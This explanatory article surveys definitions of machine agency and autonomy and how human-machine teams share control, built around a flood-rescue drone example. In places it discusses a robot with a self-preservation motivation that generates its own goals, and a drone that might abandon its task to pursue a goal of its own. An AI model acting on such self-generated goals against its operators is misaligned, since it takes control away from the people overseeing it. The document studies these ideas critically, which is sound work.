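# Autonomous action and decision making by machines, and how they are evaluated in human-machine teams

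## What are a machine agent, an autonomous action and a human-machine team?

Machines now carry out long tasks and choose between options with little human involvement. A thermostat does this in a very small way, while driverless cars, military drones and programs that write and run software do it on a larger scale. These machines seldom work alone. People set the task, monitor the machine, take over when things go wrong and have to explain the result afterwards. The study of human-machine teams is about how people and machines share that work. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and military planners have all contributed to it, each with their own vocabulary, so words such as "agent" and "autonomous" have several meanings.

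After a river floods, a rescue service might send several drones to search the area for survivors. Each drone has a camera and carries a packet of supplies that it can drop. One operator supervises all the drones from a screen and cannot look at every picture at once. Before a drone drops its packet, a human or a machine has to decide whether a shape on a roof is a person who needs help.

### Agents, goals and actions

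A machine agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines an AI agent in almost the same terms. The goal is the state of affairs that the agent works to bring about, and the machine need not be aware of it. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermostat, which has a preference for a pleasant room embedded in it but arguably does not know this. Such preferences are often really the designer's, just as the drones' goal is really the rescue service's.

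*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) counts a machine as an agent if its actions affect what it senses later, over a stretch of time. A thermostat qualifies because turning on the heater warms the room and changes the next reading. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on command also fails, while one that corrects as the writer types might pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted that their definition also includes bacteria, and thought the class too large to be useful without further conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, adds the condition that an agent must learn from experience, which would exclude the thermostat and many drones.

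An action is a step by which the agent changes something, such as turning a rotor, sending a message or releasing a packet. Most engineering work uses this definition, but some philosophers use a stricter one. According to *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), behaviour counts as action only if it can be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons. A hiccup has a cause but no reason, so it is not an action, and neither is a mosquito's bite. A drone's release of a packet would be an action only if, in addition to the explanation in terms of circuitry, "there was a person on the roof" could reasonably count as the reason for it.

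### Perceiving, reasoning, selecting

Making a decision means choosing one of several options, and it includes determining what those options are. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes people and machines as following the same sequence, in which they perceive, reason and select a course of action.

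As a drone flies over the flood, its camera produces a grid of numbers. The software might first perceive, deciding whether a bright patch is an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. It might then reason from those labels that the object is a person, that water surrounds the roof, and that no boat is near. It would then select among circling, alerting the operator, dropping the packet and flying on.

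Sparrow and colleagues chose the word "select" over "decide" on purpose, because the machine has already made decisions by the time it gets there. A person who looks at a brown dog just sees a brown dog, and the work happens below awareness. The designers of a machine have to build every step from the raw sensor reading to the label "dog", through explicit instructions or through training, and the machine can go wrong at any of them. (The three steps do not always separate cleanly, Sparrow and colleagues caution, either in people or in some kinds of AI.)

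Even if the operator must approve every drop, the drone can make decisions that nobody reviews. If the software labels a huddled survivor as a tarpaulin, no request for approval appears, and the operator never learns that there was anything to approve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Union's own privacy watchdog, makes the general point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the suggestion on a user's screen often reflects a series of decisions the system has already made.

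A machine can hand over to a person at various points. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes standards text in which the model inside a system produces predictions, and recommendations, decisions and actions follow from them. The system can carry out these later steps, people can, or they can divide the steps between them.

### Automation, autonomy, and acting without deciding

Automation is the transfer of a function, typically a fixed one, from a person to a machine. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz give the example of a toaster that runs for the same time whatever the bread, and burns the kinds that burn easily. A toaster that sensed the browning and stopped at the right moment would be closer to what many engineers mean by autonomy. Their clothes dryer is between the two, because it adapts its heat to the moisture it senses but its owner can force it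 to a fixed setting. "Automated" therefore describes an activity better than a device, as the German research institute bidt points out in *Autonomous systems*: driving becomes automated, and the car is just the device that does it.

Autonomy, in its plainest sense, is how far a machine carries out a task without human involvement. A toaster has a lot of autonomy by this measure, since it needs no help once the lever is down, but its task is tiny and the designer has fixed every step. Asking whether a machine is autonomous is therefore not very useful unless the task is named. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates how involved the person is, how complex the machine is, and which task the machine performs, and treats the task as the most important. A toaster and a landmine are both very simple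 automatic devices, but they perform very different tasks. A self-driving car may pick its own route while a person still picks the destination. People still disagree about where automation stops and autonomy starts, and about whether an autonomous machine must be able to change its own goals.

A machine acts autonomously when it carries out an action without further human input, even if a person chose the steps beforehand. It decides autonomously when it selects among the options, or determines what they are, without a person making the selection. A drone that flies a search path drawn by the operator acts autonomously. If it also picks which street to search next, it decides autonomously. A machine can also make decisions without carrying them out. For example, software might rank the roofs by urgency while boat crews do all the rescuing.

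*How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on how people use computers, makes the same distinction between "execution" and "decision". Of the papers it covers, 99 (about two thirds) dealt with both, and 36 concentrated on decision with little or no attention to execution. Two studied multiplayer games in which one player directs and another acts. Often, though, the two were hard to separate in the activity being studied, as they are with the drones. To hold a path in gusty wind, a drone must choose rotor speeds many times a second. Whether those choices count as decisions depends, again, on which task one means.

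Deciding what the options are deserves as much attention as choosing among them. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (2013), a 1991 conference paper that went online much later, criticized earlier work for neglecting this step because it aimed to build aids for human decision makers. The paper proposes testing whether an agent is an autonomous decision maker by whether it can both pose and resolve questions about its surroundings and about which actions are desirable. For example, when a drone offers its operator three drop points, the operator makes the final choice, but from options the drone selected.

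### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who supervise machines do so in one of three roles, and the usual names for them refer to a control loop.

- A person *in the loop* must approve each action. The drone finds a survivor, hovers, and waits for permission to drop.
- A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. The drone announces a drop and goes ahead unless the operator cancels it.
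- A person *out of the loop* takes no part during operation. The drone drops the packet, and the operator finds out from the log.

The terms are best known from the debate over weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to classify armed robots. They apply to each task separately, so the flood operator could be out of the loop for a drone's altitude, on it for the route and in it for drops, all at the same time. People still have influence when they are "out of the loop". As CNAS notes of autonomous weapons, a human would still put the weapon into operation, and humans would have written its rules.

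Definitions of "human out of the loop" differ on whether the person does not intervene or cannot. BSI's *Human out of the loop* (2024), an entry in a British aviation glossary, requires that a human be unable to intervene or give guidance, and CNAS agrees. Under this definition, a drone's operator is out of the loop if the drone flies behind a hill and loses its radio link, regardless of what the designers intended.

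The labels also leave out how much time the operator has to act, which seems a serious gap. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator can veto an interception. The military analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the operator has half a second to use that veto. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome is formally in the loop because they have to give the command to fire, but they must do so almost at once for the interception to work. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but their supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. An operator who receives approval requests from several drones at once has a milder form of the same problem.

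### Authority, responsibility and the team

Authority is the permission to decide or act. It can be narrower than ability, as when a drone that is able to drop its packet has to wait for approval. It can also be wider, as when the rescue service permits drops at dusk, when the camera cannot tell a person from a dog. The word "agent" can imply authority, since Franklin and Graesser found that it commonly means either someone who acts or someone who acts in another's place with permission. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, made permission central to autonomy. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the board said that autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorized entity that acts "within specific boundaries". For the drones, the boundaries might be the edge of the flood zone and a ban on drops near power lines.

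People can also lack authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, and the person who has it may not be the one with authority. If a packet injures a survivor, the operator may have to answer for a drop that the drone selected under settings someone else wrote. A briefing by the Defense Science Board lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems.

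A human-machine team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine agent whose work towards a shared goal depends on each other. In the most familiar arrangement the person operates the machine and there is a strict hierarchy. Sparrow and colleagues observe that things get harder once the two work as teammates, because a new kind of failure appears. Several plans might work, but the machine follows one while the person follows another. Say the operator sends a boat to the roof on the left, expecting the drone to take the right. The drone, whose software expected the boat to go right, also goes left. Each plan was fine and the person on the right-hand roof gets nothing. It is hard to pin that on either party. (Whether a machine can be a teammate in the full sense is a separate dispute.)

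### A short history

The modern discussion starts with the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. He gave people the advantage in improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment, and Air & Space Forces Magazine remarked that most people would still do so today. The list suggests giving each function to whichever is better at it, but later researchers grew wary of this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work off their hands. A pilot who hands the flying to a drone's software becomes a supervisor, which is a different job with different ways to fail. The belief that people and machines will fit neatly together has a mocking name, the "MABA-MABA trap", for "men are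 better at, machines are better at".

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed supervisory control, partly for undersea robots whose operators had slow communications. A person sets goals and monitors, while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. Sheridan's scale of levels came out of this work. Goodrich and colleagues point out that the scale describes a relationship, in terms of who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening, and assumes the machine is able to do the task.

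Software agents, programs that carried out tasks in networks and file systems, appeared in the 1990s. Franklin and Graesser collected about a dozen definitions of the term from IBM, Apple and several universities, and found no general agreement. In the same decade, researchers worked on mixed initiative, in which a person and a program take turns leading a single task and either can start the next step.

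Language-model agents, which arrived in the 2020s, are language models with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines them by a closed loop, much like the thermostat's, in which the system observes, keeps track of its state, chooses, acts, and adjusts to the result. This excludes a single question to a chatbot and a fixed script. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts the control loop, the interface and the permissions as parts of the agent alongside the language model, and notes that changing the interface can affect how well a coding agent performs even when the model stays the same.

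People still disagree about how to define an agent, as they did with earlier technology. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which could cover autonomous action that involves very little choice. Anthropic describes them as models that direct their own processes and tool use, which is closer to autonomous decision making. Users can be confused too. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, summarised by Lassiter and Bent, some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

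## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

A machine that carries out a task without human involvement may be good enough to need no help, may be allowed to continue without approval, or may have flown out of radio range. Engineers and philosophers who wanted a more exact definition of autonomy have focused on different parts of this idea, and some have left humans out of the definition altogether. A thermostat and a drone that searches a flooded town for survivors are each autonomous under some of these definitions but not others.

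### Needing no help, and having nobody in charge

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues pointed out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that everyday speech uses "autonomous" in two senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Neither guarantees the other, since a region can run its own affairs badly and a very capable person can have a strict boss.

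Bradshaw and colleagues charted self-sufficiency from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. A machine at the bottom left can do little and has little freedom, so it burdens its operators. At the top left, it has more freedom than its abilities justify, which is over-trust. At the bottom right, it could do the job but people or rules prevent it, which is under-reliance. At the top right, the machine is both able and free, and the chart labels this corner "not well understood". People who work with such a machine often cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, who co-wrote the article, calls this "strong silent automation".

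The flood drones could have any of four problems. A drone is a burden if someone has to steer it around every chimney. Its operators over-trust it if they let it drop packets at dusk, when its camera is unreliable, and under-rely on it if they make it ask before every turn on a clear day. If a drone flies and chooses well but never reports which roofs it has checked, the boat crews can't tell which ones are left.

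The article's example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have been very costly. This was not obviously a mistake. Under-reliance means holding back a machine that is competent enough for the situation, and NASA could not be sure that the rovers were. When one wrong turn can end a mission and nobody can repair the damage, even a fairly reliable machine may need close supervision. The chart has no axis for the cost of failure, although that cost was NASA's reason for supervising the rovers so closely.

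Research on trust uses a similar grid but compares the machine's performance with the person's. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments by Dzindolet and others, in which misuse means relying on a machine that does worse than the person and disuse means rejecting one that does better. People new to an automated aid tended towards misuse. After some experience with it they tended towards disuse, even when the aid outperformed them, but continuous feedback on how the two compared eliminated this tendency. Comparing a machine with a person is easier than establishing whether it is good enough, but the answers can differ, since a drone may spot survivors better than a tired operator and still miss too many.

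Bradshaw and colleagues say that a thermostat has an "admirable degree" of both properties within its limited task, until it goes out of calibration. The same device would work poorly outdoors in Antarctica. They therefore consider "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person is competent at everything. They also reject the popular practice of ranking machines by level of autonomy. A single drone has several positions on their chart, perhaps a good one for holding its altitude in wind and a poor one for distinguishing survivors from tarpaulins.

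Self-directedness and authority seem similar, but a machine can have one without the other. For example, a drone that loses its radio link behind a hill is free from outside control, but nobody has given it permission to do anything new. The article does connect the two: only people decide how to delegate authority to machines and answer for the consequences.

### Free from whom?

If autonomy means freedom from control, it has to be freedom from someone's control. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, describes several attempts to make this measurable. Brainov and Hexmoor distinguished three kinds of autonomy: from the agent's user, from its environment and from the other agents in its group. In an early model by Barber and Martin, an agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone and none if it only takes commands. When agents share a decision, each has less autonomy the more of them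 there are, so a drone that votes with two others on where to search has more autonomy than a drone that votes with nine others.

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, later refined this. No agent is free from every kind of interference, so they extended an argument by Castelfranchi to ask which kinds reduce autonomy. Other agents can change an agent's surroundings, influence its beliefs, or help determine which goals and subgoals it pursues. In the flood, a boat might move into a drone's path, the operator might report that a street is already clear, or the operator might order the drone to search the school first. Barber and Martin count only the order as a loss of autonomy. They define an agent's autonomy as the degree to which other agents do not intervene in its decisions about how to pursue a goal.

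Applying the definition of autonomy to one goal at a time makes it easier to settle whether a thermostat is autonomous. A thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room within a temperature range but not in choosing the set point. People who disagree about whether "the thermostat" is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more. Similarly, a drone might be fully autonomous in choosing which street to search next but have no autonomy in setting the boundaries of the search.

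The definition is weakest in its distinction between influencing an agent's beliefs and giving it commands. Suppose the operator falsely tells a drone that every street but one is clear. The drone will go to the remaining street as surely as if the operator had ordered it there, yet by this definition its autonomy has not changed. Barber and Martin accept that it can be difficult to trace a change inside an agent to a particular intervention, especially when nobody knows how the agent works, and they leave classifying interventions to future work. Their definition also leaves out skill, so a drone that chooses its streets badly still has complete autonomy if nobody interferes.

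### Goals of its own

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. The definition is written in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. An object has attributes and can perform actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be someone else's. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate goals. This use of "agent" is much wider than most engineers would accept, since it requires no sensing. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee and is only an object again when it serves no purpose.

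Some agents must produce their own goals from motivations, because if every agent took its goals from another agent, the goals would have no source. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a robot that fits tyres to cars. It has three motivations: achievement (getting tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, it may replace the goal of fitting a tyre with the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it may generate the goal of pausing. They count this robot as autonomous, but not a thermostat, because a thermostat serves its owner's goal and cannot generate another. Castelfranchi also linked autonomy to motivation, but Luck and d'Inverno hold that autonomy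 has no degrees: "It either exists or it does not." An autonomous agent can still depend on others, since it may take orders when that suits its own motivations.

This test is too easy to pass. The robot's hunger is a rule about battery levels that an engineer wrote, and many drones already fly home when the battery is low. Luck and colleagues represent a motivation as a name, a number for its strength, and a marker for whether the strength can vary. A programmer could give a thermostat a motivation called "comfort", whose strength rises as the room gets warmer and which generates the goal of cooling the room. The thermostat would then count as autonomous, even though it behaved exactly as before. The distinction is supposed to be absolute, so it should not depend on how the programmer describes the software.

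Luck and colleagues accept independence from others as a practical approximation to autonomy, and they warn that the strong version of their idea could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles. If an agent sets its own agenda, then by definition nobody else can reduce its autonomy, so its designers can only choose its motivations beforehand and hope they chose well.

### Noticing that there is a decision to make

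Some machines choose well among options but depend on a person to notice that a choice is needed, so John Fox and Paul Krause, in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, wanted an autonomous decision maker to pose questions as well as resolve them. Their example is HOMER, a simulated submersible that was told to collect a package from a pier. It planned a route but found a large ship in its way. Although its instruction mentioned none of this, HOMER had to perceive the ship, recognise that the ship affected its plan, and make a new one.

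Fox and Krause sketch how a program might do the same more generally. It would have a template for each type of decision, with a condition for starting, a rule for proposing options and a condition for stopping. For instance, a diagnosis starts when the program has an abnormal observation with no known cause. The program then proposes causes as options and stops when it confirms one. Until then, it sorts the options by the arguments it has found. An option is *conceivable* if no argument eliminates it, *possible* if some argument also supports it, and *plausible* if, in addition, no argument opposes it.

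A flood drone could use such a template when it detects an unidentified bright patch on a roof. It would propose that the patch is a person, a dog or a tarpaulin. If the patch then moved by itself, that would support the first two explanations and count against the tarpaulin, and the drone could circle for a closer look. A thermostat doesn't generate explanations; it only checks whether the room is too warm, a test its designer chose.

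Fox and Krause's test catches a failure that the relational definitions miss. The drone that mistakes a survivor for a tarpaulin has failed to recognise that it had a decision to make, even though nobody interfered with it.

There is little evidence, however, that a program can detect when a decision is needed. Fox and Krause report that simple medical rules were about as accurate as a probabilistic program, at around 70%, while using only half the available symptom data. But the records came from some 400 patients with an established diagnosis, so the comparison did not test whether a program could detect that a patient needed diagnosing. Fox and Krause only outlined the design for autonomous agents, and they gave that work a lower priority than decision aids. The design is also limited because a program with templates detects only the types of decision for which somebody has supplied a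 template.

### Measuring how often a machine would need help

Goodrich and colleagues propose a way to measure part of a machine's autonomy. They define a task as a set of possible states of the world, the starting states, the goal states, a rule for how the world changes, and a time limit. They define a robot as hardware with an algorithm. When the algorithm runs from a starting state, the world goes through a sequence of states called a trajectory.

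- *Behaviour potential* (BP) is the set of all trajectories that the algorithm can produce within the time limit, from any state.
- *Success potential* (SP) is the set of those trajectories that pass through a goal state in time.
- *Fulfilment* is the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential, or |SP|/|BP|.

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 succeeds without help wherever it starts. If its fulfilment is 0.6, four in ten of its trajectories fail unless someone intervenes.

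Their thermostat controls an air conditioner, with the goal of bringing a room to a chosen temperature or below within 20 minutes. The room can start anywhere between −30°C and 30°C. Suppose the chosen temperature is 20°C, only whole degrees count, and the air conditioner cools the room by one degree every two minutes. Of the 61 possible starting temperatures, 51 are already at 20°C or below, and the air conditioner can cool the room in time from the other ten, so fulfilment is 61/61 = 1. With a weaker air conditioner that takes four minutes per degree, rooms that start at 26°C or above would miss the deadline, and fulfilment would drop to 56/61, or about 0.92, even though the algorithm is the same.

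With a strong enough air conditioner, the thermostat gets a perfect fulfilment score even though it can do almost nothing. Goodrich and colleagues explain this by separating two attributes of autonomy. The thermostat is autonomous in that it needs no human input, but its behaviour potential is tiny. They measure capability by the size of the success potential, and use fulfilment only to measure how little a machine relies on others. A flood drone probably has an enormous range of behaviour but lower fulfilment than the thermostat.

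They also tried the measure on a simulated robot that crosses a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite one, past an irregular wall with narrow passages. The robot moves in the direction it intends with probability ρ and otherwise in one of the other three directions. It loses 1 point for moving into a wall and gains 2 for reaching the goal. A discount factor, γ, makes later points worth less, so a point *n* steps away is worth γ*ⁿ*. In a difficult setting (ρ = 0.4, γ = 0.9 and 40 steps), none of 50 runs reached the goal, so the fulfilment was 0. In an easy one (ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.999 and 60 steps), all 50 runs reached it, so the fulfilment was 1.

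The robot that scored zero was following the best policy for its reward, which was to stay in the open area near the start. The goal is at least 32 steps away, so with γ = 0.9 its 2 points are worth less than 0.1 at the start, while hitting a wall early on loses nearly a full point. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth about 1.9 points at the start. A machine can therefore follow an optimal policy and never complete its task, so a supplier's description of its software as optimal does not guarantee that it will complete the task.

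Comparing machines is also awkward. Goodrich and colleagues ran three policies, A, B and C, through the same 50 trials in a difficult world. A succeeded in every trial where B did and in some others, so they rank A above B. C reached the goal only twice, but one of those was in a trial where A and B both failed. They do not rank A above C, even though A's fulfilment was far higher, because C can do something that A cannot.

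How well a machine fulfils its goal can also change when other machines work alongside it. In simulations of robot swarms, roughly 45% of a swarm of 50 reached the goal on open ground, and the share was higher in larger swarms. With the most obstacles, about 20% of a swarm of 50 reached it but only a small percentage of a swarm of 200, because the obstacles split the swarm into groups that could not tell each other where the goal was. A rescue service that buys more drones may therefore get less from each. An operator who assists one drone also has less attention for everything else.

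The ratio weights all failures equally, so a packet that lands in the water counts as much as one that brings down a power line. It also does not measure whether the goal is a good one. A thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room cool succeeds at −30°C, even if that is too cold for the people in the room.

Fulfilment also depends on which starts are counted. It was 0.92 for the weaker air conditioner, but 51 of the 61 starts needed no cooling. If only the ten warm starts count, fulfilment is 5/10 for the same device with the same failures. Goodrich and colleagues say that probabilities could replace counting and leave the demonstration to future work, but someone would still have to choose the probabilities. Their grid runs all start from a single corner, although the definition covers every possible start.

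They suggest that the measure could also cover self-directedness, because a self-directed agent needs some algorithm for selecting its goals. The measure would then give that algorithm's success rate by somebody's standard, but it would not show whether anyone could overrule the algorithm.

### Acting for reasons, and controlling oneself

Philosophers have often required more of autonomy than competence and freedom. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim argue that AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence. A care robot that microwaves its owner's cat for dinner is independent, but they would not call it autonomous. Drawing on Kant, they argue that an action is autonomous only if reasons can explain it, which requires the reasons to be coherent. Hooker and Kim see ethical principles as conditions for that coherence, so they conclude that an autonomous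 action cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about ethical principles, which Hooker and Kim defend with the case of someone who lies because it is convenient. If a reason justifies an action for one person, it justifies the same action for everyone who has that reason. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless, so the liar's reasoning defeats itself. Hooker and Kim apply the same test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when its patients are not in danger. If this were general practice, other drivers would ignore sirens and the ambulance would save no time. The designer cannot avoid the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, because the reason behind all the rules would still be to save time.

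A thermostat is not autonomous in this sense, because it has no reasons for what it does. Neither is a drone whose neural network picks the drop points, because Hooker and Kim regard a network's output as a cause of behaviour and not a reason for it.

Hooker's 2018 version of the paper answers a critic, Ruffo, who thought Kantian rules too risky to program because they would forbid lying even to protect a refugee. Hooker replies that this lie passes the Kantian test because it would still keep the refugee's location from the authorities if everyone in the same position lied and the authorities believed none of them. The reply seems right, but a worse problem is that the paper's conclusion is true by definition. If a fleet of drones hurts people, it follows only that the drones were not truly autonomous, and the definition has not prevented the harm. Hooker and Kim come close to conceding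 this. They write that independent machines can ignore a code of ethics, they offer a better concept rather than an engineering solution, and they call building a machine with the right properties "an extremely daunting challenge".

Wheeler's *Autonomy* treats autonomy as control over oneself. An agent can have this without controlling everything that affects it, as when a footballer uses the wind to score from a free kick. Wheeler starts from an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, in which an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more that behaviour emerges from within the agent, and the more the agent can reflect on its own workings and change them. A thermostat scores close to zero on all three. A drone's camera software may have learned from thousands of images, but if every drone in the fleet runs the same fixed copy, no drone's behaviour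 has been shaped by its own experience. Drones that keep formation by following a few local rules, as simulated birds do, would meet the emergence criterion to some degree.

Wheeler still does not consider this full autonomy, which would require an agent to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise it with experience. It is unclear what would make such a plan the machine's own if engineers built the machine, and Wheeler treats this as an open problem. A more immediate objection for users is that a drone that has learned from its own experience and rewritten its own rules is harder to predict than one that matches the rest of the fleet. Although the drone has more control over itself, users could therefore have reason to give it less authority.

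Wheeler also recognises a milder form of autonomy, in which people cede control to a machine in some area. People who cede control take on new risks, but they lose much of the benefit if they keep it. Wheeler's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Uber had in effect let the software decide when to brake hard but relied on a safety driver to do the braking.

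### What a decision about authority needs

Suppose the rescue service is considering whether its drones may drop packets without approval. If it distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness, it will at least ask whether the drones are able enough for the freedom it would give them. Taking one goal at a time, as Barber and Martin do, helps it write a narrow permission that covers the drop and not the search area. It can estimate the drones' ability from fulfilment, provided that the test conditions resemble real floods, with dusk, rain and lost radio links in realistic proportions. It should also run a check that is easy to forget, based on Fox and Krause's test, by placing some volunteers on roofs and counting how many the drones fly past.

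The other accounts are less useful here. Whether a low-battery rule counts as a motivation doesn't affect where a packet lands, and no one will have built a drone that is autonomous in Kant's sense by the next flood. Goal generation does matter as a warning, because a drone that could abandon the search to pursue a goal of its own would need firm limits before it took off.

The service would have to judge for itself how serious a failure is. If 98 of 100 test drops succeed, fulfilment is 0.98 wherever the other two packets land. Permission looks reasonable if both fall in the water, but not if one hits a power line above a crowded roof.

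## Which forms of autonomous action and decision making can be told apart?

When a rescue service lets its drones drop packets without approval, it changes only one part of their work. People may still draw the search area, check the camera software's labels for shapes on roofs, and keep a button that recalls every drone. Engineers have proposed many ways to describe such arrangements, and most address one or more of four questions: which part of the task the machine does, who starts or stops it, how much it decides for itself, and whether its behaviour can change after it enters service.

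### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scheme is the scale that came out of Sheridan's work on undersea robots. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do such work alone, so the useful arrangements were somewhere between full human control and full computer control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked them in ten levels. Later researchers reworded the list, and the version in common use runs roughly like this, with a drone's packet drop as the example:

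| Level | What the computer does | A drone that has found a shape on a roof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator chooses a drop point and flies there by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every drop point within reach |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three drop points |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It marks one drop point |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It drops the packet when the operator presses "yes" |
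| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It drops the packet after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It drops the packet and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It drops the packet, and the operator can look up the drop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | It drops the packet and reports only the drops that its software classes as unusual |
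| 10 | Decides everything and acts regardless of the person | It drops the packet, and the operator has no say |

The drone needs no new skill to go from level 5 to level 6. If the operator does nothing, the drone keeps the packet at level 5 but drops it at level 6. This step is probably the most important on the scale for someone who supervises several drones.

Levels 2 to 4, by contrast, differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Because the scale ranks all these differences in a single order, it leaves out some sensible designs. For example, a service might want a drone that drops packets without asking but then reports every drop point it rejected, so that someone can check its choices that evening.

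### Four stages, each with its own level

Sheridan's group also worked on a mechanical arm that is hard to place on the scale. An operator recorded positions and entered commands to teach it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set amount meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and tried again. Otherwise it put the nut in a box and returned control to the operator. A person had chosen every step, as at level 1, but the computer carried out every movement, as at level 10.

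Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

- *Acquiring information* includes pointing a camera and filtering or highlighting what it picks up.
- *Analysing information* includes working out what a shape is and predicting where the water will rise.
- *Selecting an action* means choosing what to do, and most of the ten levels are about this stage.
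- *Carrying out the action* means doing it, by hand or by machine.

Under this scheme, the operator selected the arm's actions and the arm carried them out automatically. By contrast, software that ranks roofs by urgency for boat crews automates much of the analysis but none of the execution.

The scheme was also meant as a design method. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage, then considers how it would affect people's mental workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next) and complacency, and whether they would lose skills they might need later. If the effects look bad, the designer picks another level and checks again. In a second step, the designer considers the machine's reliability, the consequences of a wrong action and how easily the machine fits into the rest of the system.

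The harm a wrong action could do is "secondary" only in the order of the checks, and severe enough harm can still rule out a level of automation that passed the first one. In their example of air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues would allow a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information if it proved reliable. They would allow a computer to select and carry out actions only where the risk was low. Elsewhere, it should at most suggest an action to the controller.

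However, the method requires the designer to know in advance how a given level will affect a person's workload or awareness, and researchers still disagree about how well anyone can predict that.

### A profile for the drones

Suppose one operator supervises six drones, and the service sets these levels:

| Stage | Level | What the drone does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | Points its camera and sends pictures of any shape on a roof | Looks at the pictures that arrive |
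| Analysing information | Medium | Labels the shape | Checks the label |
| Selecting an action | Medium | Proposes one drop | Approves or refuses |
| Carrying out the action | High | Flies in and releases the packet | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |

If each drone finds a possible survivor every five minutes, the operator gets 72 proposals an hour. At 20 seconds each, they take up 24 minutes. Sometimes several arrive together and a few have to wait, so people on roofs get their supplies a little late.

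Now suppose the service changes only the selection stage, so that each drone drops its packet after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels. The operator sees the same pictures and still needs 24 minutes an hour to check them, but now has to catch mistakes before a deadline. If a second announcement arrives less than ten seconds after the first, the operator can't finish checking it before the packet falls. A slow operator now causes unchecked drops instead of delays. The service would need a screen that sorts announcements by deadline, and somebody to take over during breaks.

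A change to the analysis stage would be less visible. Suppose the drones still ask for approval but send only the shapes that their software labels as people. The operator gets fewer proposals and still approves every drop, but no longer sees the shapes labelled as tarpaulins, some of which may be survivors. A single rating of "level 5" would be the same before and after this change.

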